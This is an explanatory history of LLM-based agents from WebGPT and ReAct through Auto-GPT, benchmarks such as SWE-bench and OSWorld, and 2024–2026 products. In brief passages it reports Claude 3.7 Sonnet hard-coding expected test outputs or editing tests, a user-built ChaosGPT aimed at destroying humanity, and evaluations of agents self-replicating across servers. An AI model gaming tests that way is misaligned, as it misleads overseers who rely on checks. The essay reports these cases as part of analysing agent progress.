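Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Gwern had expected to favour agents. It helped less than generating 64 answers and selecting the best one. Judges preferred the reinforcement-learning version to plain imitation 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 version to plain imitation 68% of the time.

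A few months later, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a kitchen robot. A model that hears about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Their system, SayCan, therefore made the model choose from a list of skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge". It scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

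P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the robot can do it from here)

The language model supplied the first probability. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated the second from the scene. Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the record and scores the list again, repeating until the best choice is "done".

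Human raters judged SayCan's plans separately from what the robot did, which gives an unusually direct measure of the difference between advising on a task and carrying it out.

| Tasks | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 instructions, practice kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| All 101 instructions, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| The 15 longest tasks, either kitchen | 73% | 47% |
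| 21 requests involving drawers | 100% | 33% |

Part of this difference comes from robotics. The drawer plans were all correct, but the robot's learned movements kept failing when it had to chain them together. An agent on a computer doesn't have that problem. But on the long tasks, most failures came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. And if a skill failed, the system might not get the feedback it needed to detect the failure.

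### ReAct: a thought before each action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the model write down its reasoning between actions and added the result of each action to the text. The method relied mainly on prompting, without further training. For questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the prompt contained six worked examples. WebGPT had needed thousands of demonstrations to learn a similar job less than a year earlier.

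One of the six examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) A person wrote this example to show the model the pattern, and it goes as follows:

1. The thought sets out a plan: look up the Colorado orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The action is a Wikipedia search. The observation, which the software adds, is the start of the article.
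2. The next thought notes that this text doesn't mention the eastern sector. The action looks for that phrase further down the page, and the observation is that the sector extends into the High Plains.
3. The thought is that the elevation of the High Plains is now needed. The action searches for them, but the observation is that the name can refer to two different regions.
4. The thought picks the region in the United States, and the action searches again. The observation gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
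5. The last thought recognises this as the answer, and the action is to finish with it.

In Yao and colleagues' formal description, an ordinary agent chooses from a set of actions *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the model can write. A thought from *L* changes only the text the model reads before choosing its next action, and it doesn't affect the outside world or bring back an observation.

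The method helped most on tasks that required acting. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. With the best prompts, ReAct succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the same model without thoughts and 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert examples of each kind of task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 59.6% for human experts. On the Wikipedia questions, however, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a model that reasoned without looking anything up.

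It is unclear how general these skills were. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts for ALFWorld and found that success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. If that is right, a ReAct agent in 2022 was often following a similar example, and would have been much less useful on a task without one.

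Yao and colleagues also found an early sign that training would help. They trained smaller models on 3,000 of ReAct's successful attempts at the Wikipedia questions. A model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) then did better than a 540-billion-parameter model without this extra training did with any of the prompts they tried. This result is closer to what Gwern had predicted about learning from action than anything in WebGPT's results.

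Adept was the first company to promise a general computer agent built on this kind of model, and it did so without waiting for such results. Its September announcement, *ACT-1* (2022), presented a model that could click, type and scroll in Chrome. Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. The model adjusted the settings on a property website until a suitable house appeared. In another video, one sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers.

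Adept sped up the videos and gave no success rates, so they show only that the model could do these tasks at least once. The company said a single piece of human feedback could correct the model's mistakes. It expected most people to control computers by describing what they wanted "a few years from now".

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

By March 2023, a hobbyist could write a ReAct loop. On 17 March, Willison (2023) published a short version in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, with actions that included searching Wikipedia and doing calculations. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than those used for ReAct.

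The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT at the end of the month, and the investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI within days of it. ReAct had worked on one question at a time, while these programs were supposed to take a broad goal, such as researching a market or starting a business, and break it into tasks themselves.

BabyAGI did this with a task list and three different prompts to the same model:

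1. The program takes the first task from the list and asks the model to do it, adding the overall goal and some earlier results that look relevant.
2. It stores the model's answer in a database.
3. It shows the model the answer and asks what new tasks are needed.
4. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of importance, then starts again.

The database served as the program's memory. GPT-4's standard version could take in only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at a time, and a long job would soon exceed that. The program therefore converted each result into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and retrieved only the results that most closely matched each new task.

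The first version of BabyAGI had no web browser or other tools, so if a task was to contact ten suppliers, it could only write text about contacting them. Auto-GPT could search the web, read pages, save files and run code. At each step, the model had to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve every command, which makes it a tool by the definition used here. Users could turn off the approvals, which made it an agent.

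Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked Auto-GPT on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. One user set up a copy called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* judged it "too stupid to get very far". Karnofsky had expected people to wait until they were confident in safety before taking such steps, but in April 2023 many did not, though little depended on whether their agents succeeded.

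### Why the loops broke down

Users soon noticed that these programs tended to repeat themselves. They would search for something, save the results, forget that they had done so and search again. Yao and colleagues had found the same problem in ReAct. They examined 50 wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They also stopped each attempt after seven steps because allowing more didn't improve the results.

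They suspected that the repetition came partly from always choosing the model's most likely next piece of text. A program that predicts text is also prone to repetition because, after the same search has appeared three times in a row, a fourth is a plausible continuation.

On long tasks, the goal could also get lost among the subtasks. A program that makes its own task list can add items faster than it finishes them, and each new item may be a little further from what the user wanted. The memory didn't reliably prevent this, because it retrieved results on a similar subject, which are not always the ones that matter. For example, the fact that a supplier has already refused may be stored under a task with different wording, so the search could miss it.

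The programs also made things up. Looking up facts had reduced this problem in question answering. Yao and colleagues found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures of a model that only reasoned, and in none of ReAct's failures. But Auto-GPT and BabyAGI saved the model's own statements as results. If the model wrote that a task was complete or guessed a price, later steps could treat that as fact.

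This mattered more because the agents were bad at recovering when a step went wrong. Unhelpful search results accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures. The model had trouble rethinking its approach after one, where a person would try different search terms. Gwern's footnote had described the same weakness in programs that learn by copying people. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued around this time that such errors must compound as an output gets longer.

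Yao and colleagues showed that a little human help could be enough. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person edited two of the model's thoughts, removing a false statement and adding some hints, and the agent then finished the task. This was useful for someone working alongside the agent, but Auto-GPT's appeal was that it was supposed to work without that help.

### The first realistic tests

The stories about Auto-GPT came from enthusiasts and disappointed users, so they are poor evidence of how often it worked. Researchers provided better evidence in the second half of 2023, when they published several tests that resembled real work.

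Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023. It had 812 tasks set on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a content management system for a shop. A program checked whether the agent gave the right answer or left the site in the right state, so a sensible but failed attempt earned no credit. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2%. When told that some tasks might be impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on more than half of the possible ones. OpenAI's computer-using agent reached 58% in January 2025, and later agents have scored higher.

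GAIA, which researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and the Auto-GPT project released in November 2023, has 466 questions with short, definite answers. The questions are easy to understand but take several steps to answer, such as finding a document, reading a table in it and doing a calculation. People answered 92% correctly. GPT-4 with plugins, which let it use outside services, answered 15% correctly, even though a person had picked suitable plugins for each question.

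The GAIA team also ran Auto-GPT with GPT-4, which was nearly a direct test of what the loop added. On the easiest questions, it answered about 14% correctly, compared with 9% for GPT-4 alone. On the middle level it got less than 1% right, while GPT-4 alone got between 2% and 3%. Neither answered any of the hardest questions correctly. The loop therefore gave a small advantage on short tasks and none on longer ones, where an agent should be most useful. The team suspected that the way Auto-GPT called the model partly explained the poor results. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 67% on GAIA in February 2025, and other agents have since scored higher.

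A group based mainly at Princeton published SWE-bench, a programming test, in October 2023. It contains 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects. The model received the report and some of the project's code and had to write a change that made the project's tests pass. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. There is no human score, but programmers had already fixed every problem. The models in this first test weren't agents, since they wrote one answer without running the code or seeing the tests fail. The score therefore reflects their ability to suggest a fix as much as their ability to act. By late 2025, the best models had solved more than 80% of a human-checked subset.

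ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023, tested whether an agent could survive on its own by getting resources, copying itself to other computers and adapting to what it encountered there. The group built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 relevant tasks, ranging from searching files for a password to setting up another language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others. METR has since turned to measuring the length of tasks that agents can finish.

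These tests differ too much to combine their scores, but in each one, agents in 2023 usually failed at tasks that ordinary people could usually do. The researchers wrote their own scaffolds and got low scores too, so the weakness was not confined to amateur software.

### Herd's case for rapid improvement

Seth Herd knew that the first agents were poor when writing *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* in April 2023, but expected them to get much better soon. Herd's main evidence was that they had taken little work to build. BabyAGI had taken about three days, and GPT-4 had written all its code. Herd reasoned that if a first version was that easy, improvements might also be easier than people had thought.

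Other researchers had also already built systems that could be added to these agents, including some that let GPT-4 use image models and other software, and one called Reflexion that had a model learn from its own mistakes. Agents would gain from every new model and every improvement to the scaffold. Herd predicted that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking up things to do and doing them.

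On 18 April, Herd (2023) gave a fuller argument in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. Herd compared a language model to a person who has an excellent automatic command of language but cannot direct their own thinking or remember events. Herd argued that scaffolds were starting to supply the missing abilities, and that these abilities strengthen one another in people.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that agents that were easy to build would also be easy to improve. Those three days were spent building the scaffold, which was the easy part. The agents repeated themselves, lost track of what they were doing and invented results largely because of how the model behaved, and a better task list could only partly fix that.

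A later commenter on the April post, apparently Herd, conceded that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected" and gave three reasons. Models were worse than expected at reasoning step by step, since people seldom write down all their steps, and this improved only when companies trained models for it specifically. Agents had trouble reading web pages from the code alone and needed to see them as images. And companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents. A quickly written scaffold could not have fixed any of these problems, because the first two concerned the models' training or abilities and the third concerned companies' priorities.

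For the years up to 2023, then, the length of the tool-to-agent gap depends almost entirely on whether "arrival" means that people built agents or that the agents worked. People tried to make GPT-3 act within weeks of getting access to it, and Auto-GPT came out about two weeks after GPT-4. Tallinn was right that the loop would be trivial to write and that somebody would write it, but he had assumed a far more capable AI. The same kind of loop running GPT-4 answered about one in seven of GAIA's easiest questions.

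## 2024 to 2026: computer-use and coding agents become products

Agents still use nearly the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, but companies can now charge for them. Auto-GPT used GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained mainly for conversation. Companies have since trained models to take actions and improved the software around them.

### The main releases

Cognition, a start-up, announced the coding agent Devin in March 2024, about a year after Auto-GPT. It reported that Devin had fixed 13.9% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, compared with a previous best of below 5%. The large companies began releasing agents that autumn.

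| Date | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | A coding agent with its own cloud computer, on general sale from December 2024 |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use (Anthropic) | Control of a screen, mouse and keyboard, for developers |
| December 2024 | Project Mariner (Google) | A research prototype that works in a web browser |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A browsing agent for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan |
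| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A coding agent that runs in the user's command line |
| May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | A coding agent that handles several jobs at once in the cloud |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Operator's browsing combined with research and a command line |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | An agent for documents and other office files |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | A model for long coding and office jobs |
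| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's new leading model |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | A faster and cheaper successor to Fable 5.1 |

The last three rows list models, because a new model can improve every agent that runs on it. For example, Anthropic reported that a change across a 50-million-line codebase took a day with Fable 5 and would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

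### An interface designed for the model

Programmers work in editors that highlight mistakes and let them jump between files, but early coding agents had only a plain command line. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would also benefit from better software, and kept the model fixed so that any difference in the results would come from the software.

GPT-4 Turbo worked through a small set of commands. One opened a file and showed 100 lines at a time, and another searched the project and listed at most 50 matches. An edit command replaced a range of lines and showed the result. If the edit broke the program's syntax, the software discarded it and prompted the model to try again.

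On 300 SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it had to write its answer in one go, 11.0% when it could work in an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with the new commands. Working in a loop quadrupled the score even without the new commands, although it had done little for Auto-GPT on GAIA. The loop probably helped more here because a failed program produces an error message, which helps the model work out what to change.

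Some details mattered more than one might expect. Yang and colleagues also tried a search tool that showed one match at a time, as many editors for people do. The score fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the model scored with no special search tool, because the model paged through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its context window. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines cut the score to 12.7%.

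Stronger models need less help from scaffolds. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long software tasks, contrasts SWE-agent with its successor mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. But scaffolds still make a difference in some settings. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with a neutral scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

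### Seeing the screen

A coding agent can work entirely in text, but most office software is designed for a person using a mouse. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) tests whether agents can use such software. The agent gets a real Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine and a request, such as to duplicate two slides. It replies with actions like "click at position (300, 540)" or "press enter", and a script then checks the files and settings.

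The best agent that saw only screenshots completed 5.8% of the tasks. GPT-4 completed 12.2% when it had a text list of the windows and buttons. The agents had trouble giving exact positions on the screen, repeated themselves, and got confused when an unexpected window opened.

Companies responded by training models to use computers through screenshots. Claude 3 Opus had scored 2.4% from screenshots in Xie and colleagues' test. Six months later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to use a computer, scored 14.9%. It was also a stronger model in other ways, so the gain can't all be attributed to that training. *CUA-SWE* (2026) mentions two projects from outside the big companies: UI-TARS, a model that learns to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which supplies recorded demonstrations for training other models.

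By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on a corrected version of the test, without the text list or a separate channel for running code, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). It had up to 100 steps per task, while the agents of 2024 had 15.

Steelman Labs, a company working on computer use, argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface instead of clicking through menus as a person would, and spend huge amounts of reasoning on ways around it. Even an agent limited to a mouse and keyboard can open a command-line window and type commands. Such workarounds are fine if the user only wants the result, but they won't help with a program that can be used only through its graphical interface.

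### Training on work a computer can check

In reinforcement learning on a verifiable task, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful sequences of steps more likely. Bug fixing suits this method well because a project's own tests can check the fixes and developers can collect thousands of problems like those in SWE-bench.

The clearest public evidence comes from mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained in this way on problems with checkable answers, without first giving it examples of worked solutions. The model's score on a hard competition for American school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The evidence for agents is less direct. OpenAI said it had trained the first Codex model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, so that it would run tests repeatedly until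 they passed, but the company didn't publish a score for the same model without that training.

A side effect also points to this kind of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a program return the exact values that the tests expected, or changed the tests, without solving the general problem, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the report. A model that had only copied human programmers would seldom do that, but a model rewarded for passing tests could easily learn to.

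### Thinking for longer before acting

ReAct's model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before each action. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at much greater length, and its competitors soon had similar models. DeepSeek's model began writing longer reasoning during training without being instructed to, so this improvement came partly from the previous one.

Many models now have a setting that controls how much they reason, which makes the effect of reasoning easy to measure. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at several of these settings on a test of long computer tasks.

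| Effort | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| High | 36.9% | 68.9% |
| Extra high | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Maximum | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The partial score rises at every step. Full completions dip at the third setting, probably by chance, since the test has only 108 tasks. Longer reasoning also seems to help more as models improve. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5.1's advantage over Fable 5 is largest at the higher settings.

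### Shortening the record of past work

Long tasks can still exceed a model's context window, and old material can distract the model even before that. SWE-agent kept the last five results in full and reduced each earlier one to a single line. With the trimmed history, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300 problems, compared with 15.0% with the full history. The difference is nine problems, so it is suggestive at best.

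In later products, when the text approaches the context limit, the scaffold asks the model to summarise what it has done and what remains, then starts afresh from that summary. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to work through this process, and reported that the model could continue on one job for more than 24 hours. Such runs would be impossible without some way of clearing space. The summaries' effect on the quality of the work is harder to judge, and a summary that omits a user's condition can spoil the result hours later.

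### Teams with one coordinator

A developer can have a lead agent split a job among helper agents, each starting with a short, fresh context, so that no single agent has to keep track of everything. R&D World (2026) collected companies' self-reported scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. Teams usually use more computation in total, which may explain some of the gain.

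Agents seem to work together better when they have a coordinator. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026, Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one calls another as if it were a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they interact as long-lived equals with nobody in charge.

Teams of agents can produce a lot of working software when it is easy to check whether the software works. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, using $20,000 of computing, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system.

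### OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified

Two tests cover most of this period. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, after professional programmers screened out ones that seemed unfair. The table gives the best score, or one of the best, at each date.

| Date | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 12.2% (April 2024) | 33.2% (August 2024) |
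| October 2024 | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps | 49.0% |
| Early 2025 | 38.1% (January) | 62.3% (February) |
| Second half of 2025 | about 61% (October) | 74.9% (August) |
| February 2026 | – | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | 85.4% | 95.5% |
| August 2026 | 90.2% | – |
| Human baseline | 72.4% | None |

The OSWorld scores since summer 2025 are for the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, so they aren't fully comparable with the earlier scores in the column. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a Chinese system, has the highest score.

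The human baseline for OSWorld is only about 72% because Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had not used the programs before. The median task took them 112 seconds. Agents have therefore overtaken competent beginners at tasks that take about two minutes. Experienced users of the same programs would presumably have scored higher than the students.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most of the test's tasks need fewer than ten steps, that many can be done without the graphical interface, and that success often depends on guessing what an ambiguous instruction means. The maintainers also keep changing the test. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that no automatic procedure checks whether the 369 fixed tasks are feasible.

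Some of the scoring errors lower the agents' scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed attempts from five tests of this kind and found that 15.3% had been scored wrongly. In most of these, the agent had succeeded in a way the checking script didn't recognise, and in the rest the task was broken. If the same share applied to OSWorld, an agent that scored 86% should have scored about 88%.

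The short tasks are a bigger problem because they make computer use look almost solved. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), by the test's creators and their collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, look up an employee number in an earlier report, notice an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy.

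Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the old test but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Its average partial score was 54.8%, so it often did much of a task but missed something. The agents forgot conditions, overlooked new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and fixing their own mistakes. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. Two months later, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks, more than twice as many, but an agent working alone would still return incomplete or wrong work more often than not.

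In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, couldn't solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for.

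The other fault is that models had been trained on the answers, because the problems come from public projects whose solutions are online. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some problems.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June. Even if every problem it missed was flawed, it must have passed about 60 that reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. It may have inferred some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but memorization is the more obvious explanation for many of them.

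Real ability also rose. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as the replacement after finding much less evidence of memorised answers on it. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on this benchmark, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Both benchmarks measure whether a patch passes automated tests, so the scores don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on much other published work. A computer can check such a proof only after somebody has rewritten it in a language like Lean, in which every step must be explicit, even if it looks trivial to a mathematician. People expected the rewriting to take years.

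On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had done it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems, generating six billion tokens. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, did not write the proofs. During the run, Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But people had chosen the theorem beforehand, and the agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover a proof. People also dealt with the failure of the first attempts, in which the agents started well, then lost track of the project and stopped cooperating.

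The solution was to move the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built. It maps every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can use the map to pick a statement that is ready to prove, and can search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. The map therefore held much of what a lead agent would otherwise have had to remember. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group, describes this linked tree of statements as the platform's key idea in its own account of the project.

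Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to spend five years on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, Buzzard reported that he had compiled the code and run an independent check, which it passed. He also noted that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the proof, and that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's whole mathematics library. Work remains on his project, including a guide to the modern proof that people can explore.

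Proofs in Lean suit agents unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to a task like planning a marketing campaign. An agent learns within minutes whether a step is valid, without waiting for a person, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Once Lean accepts a lemma, any other agent can use it regardless of who wrote it or how, so agents don't build on one another's mistakes. BabyAGI, by contrast, treated whatever the model wrote as a result and stored it. At the end, people only had to check that the final statement was Fermat's and that the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

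Two months later Anthropic repeated the exercise with one lead agent and 999 helpers, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. They had only general tools such as a command line, shared files and an ordinary database, which they used to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as much text output as the earlier run and a proof one-seventh as long.

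Differences in starting material and team size complicate the comparison. The second team received a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also had far more agents. A better model probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

### Did agency come from wrapping a tool or from training?

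Tallinn expected a trivial program around a tool to be enough. We can test this by comparing the results when researchers changed only the scaffold with the results when they kept the scaffold simple and changed the model.

Better scaffolds took GPT-4 Turbo from 11.0% to 18.0% on coding problems, and GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on puzzles. Newer models made a larger difference. Working with little more than screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, models raised the best OSWorld score from 5.8% to 86.0% in 28 months. The extra steps helped, but the models of 2024 probably would not have come close to 86% with them. In coding, mini-SWE-agent gave different models the same bare command line. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about 22% of problems with GPT-4o from late 2024 and about 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 from mid-2025.

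Cognition's experience was similar. It founded its business on agents that would run in the cloud for hours, but in the first year, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, "the models weren't there yet". This is a customer story on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic has an interest in crediting its models. But the admission is awkward for Cognition, which sells a scaffold.

Tallinn's loop was therefore only a start for models of this strength. Gwern's claim that systems learn more by acting looks much better supported than it did after WebGPT. But the new training worked on models that had already learned most of what they knew from human text, as Barak had said. It also worked first in code and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. Karnofsky's 2011 objection that nobody could simulate the real world for training still applies, and agents remain weakest at the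 long, messy tasks where such a simulation would help most.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement makes a stronger claim, that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not engineers want this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tampering with tests is some evidence for it, since Anthropic didn't want that. *If Anyone Builds It* also gives a simpler explanation, that companies were trying to build agents because users and investors wanted them. This accounts for more of what happened between 2024 and 2026, and it fits Karnofsky's view that software acts when people decide to let it. For example, Cognition has given Devin the ability to watch a company's chat channel and start on a problem before anyone asks for help.

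## How long a task agents can finish, and how fast that has grown

A test like OSWorld becomes less useful as scores approach 100%, and SWE-bench Verified reached that point in less than two years. To track agents for longer, researchers need a scale with no upper limit. METR, which tested in 2023 whether agents could survive on their own, uses the time people need to complete a task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent running on that model will succeed half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. This helps explain why Auto-GPT disappointed its users, who were asking GPT-4 to research markets and start businesses.

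### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR works out a model's time horizon in five steps.

1. Researchers collect tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used about 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents.
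3. The agent attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the agent must do about as well as the people did.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any length of task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

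Some of the tasks from the original paper show the range.

| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

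The people had about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. For the rest, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 3.3.

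The formula for the curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. Because the model uses logarithms, each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty in it, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

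Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The natural logarithms of those odds are 1.39 and −1.39, a fall of 2.77. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so β is 2.77 ÷ 4, or about 0.69, which means each doubling of length halves the odds. The odds are 1 to 1 after two doublings, so the time horizon is one hour.

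| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

METR's software finds the values of *h* and β whose curve best fits all the passes and fails. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The curve also gives an 80% time horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% one and is 15 minutes here.

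To measure growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### What a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean

A time horizon is different from the length of time an agent can keep running. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can also result from repeated failures, which can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). OpenAI's report that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could continue on a job for more than 24 hours therefore described its endurance, not its time horizon.

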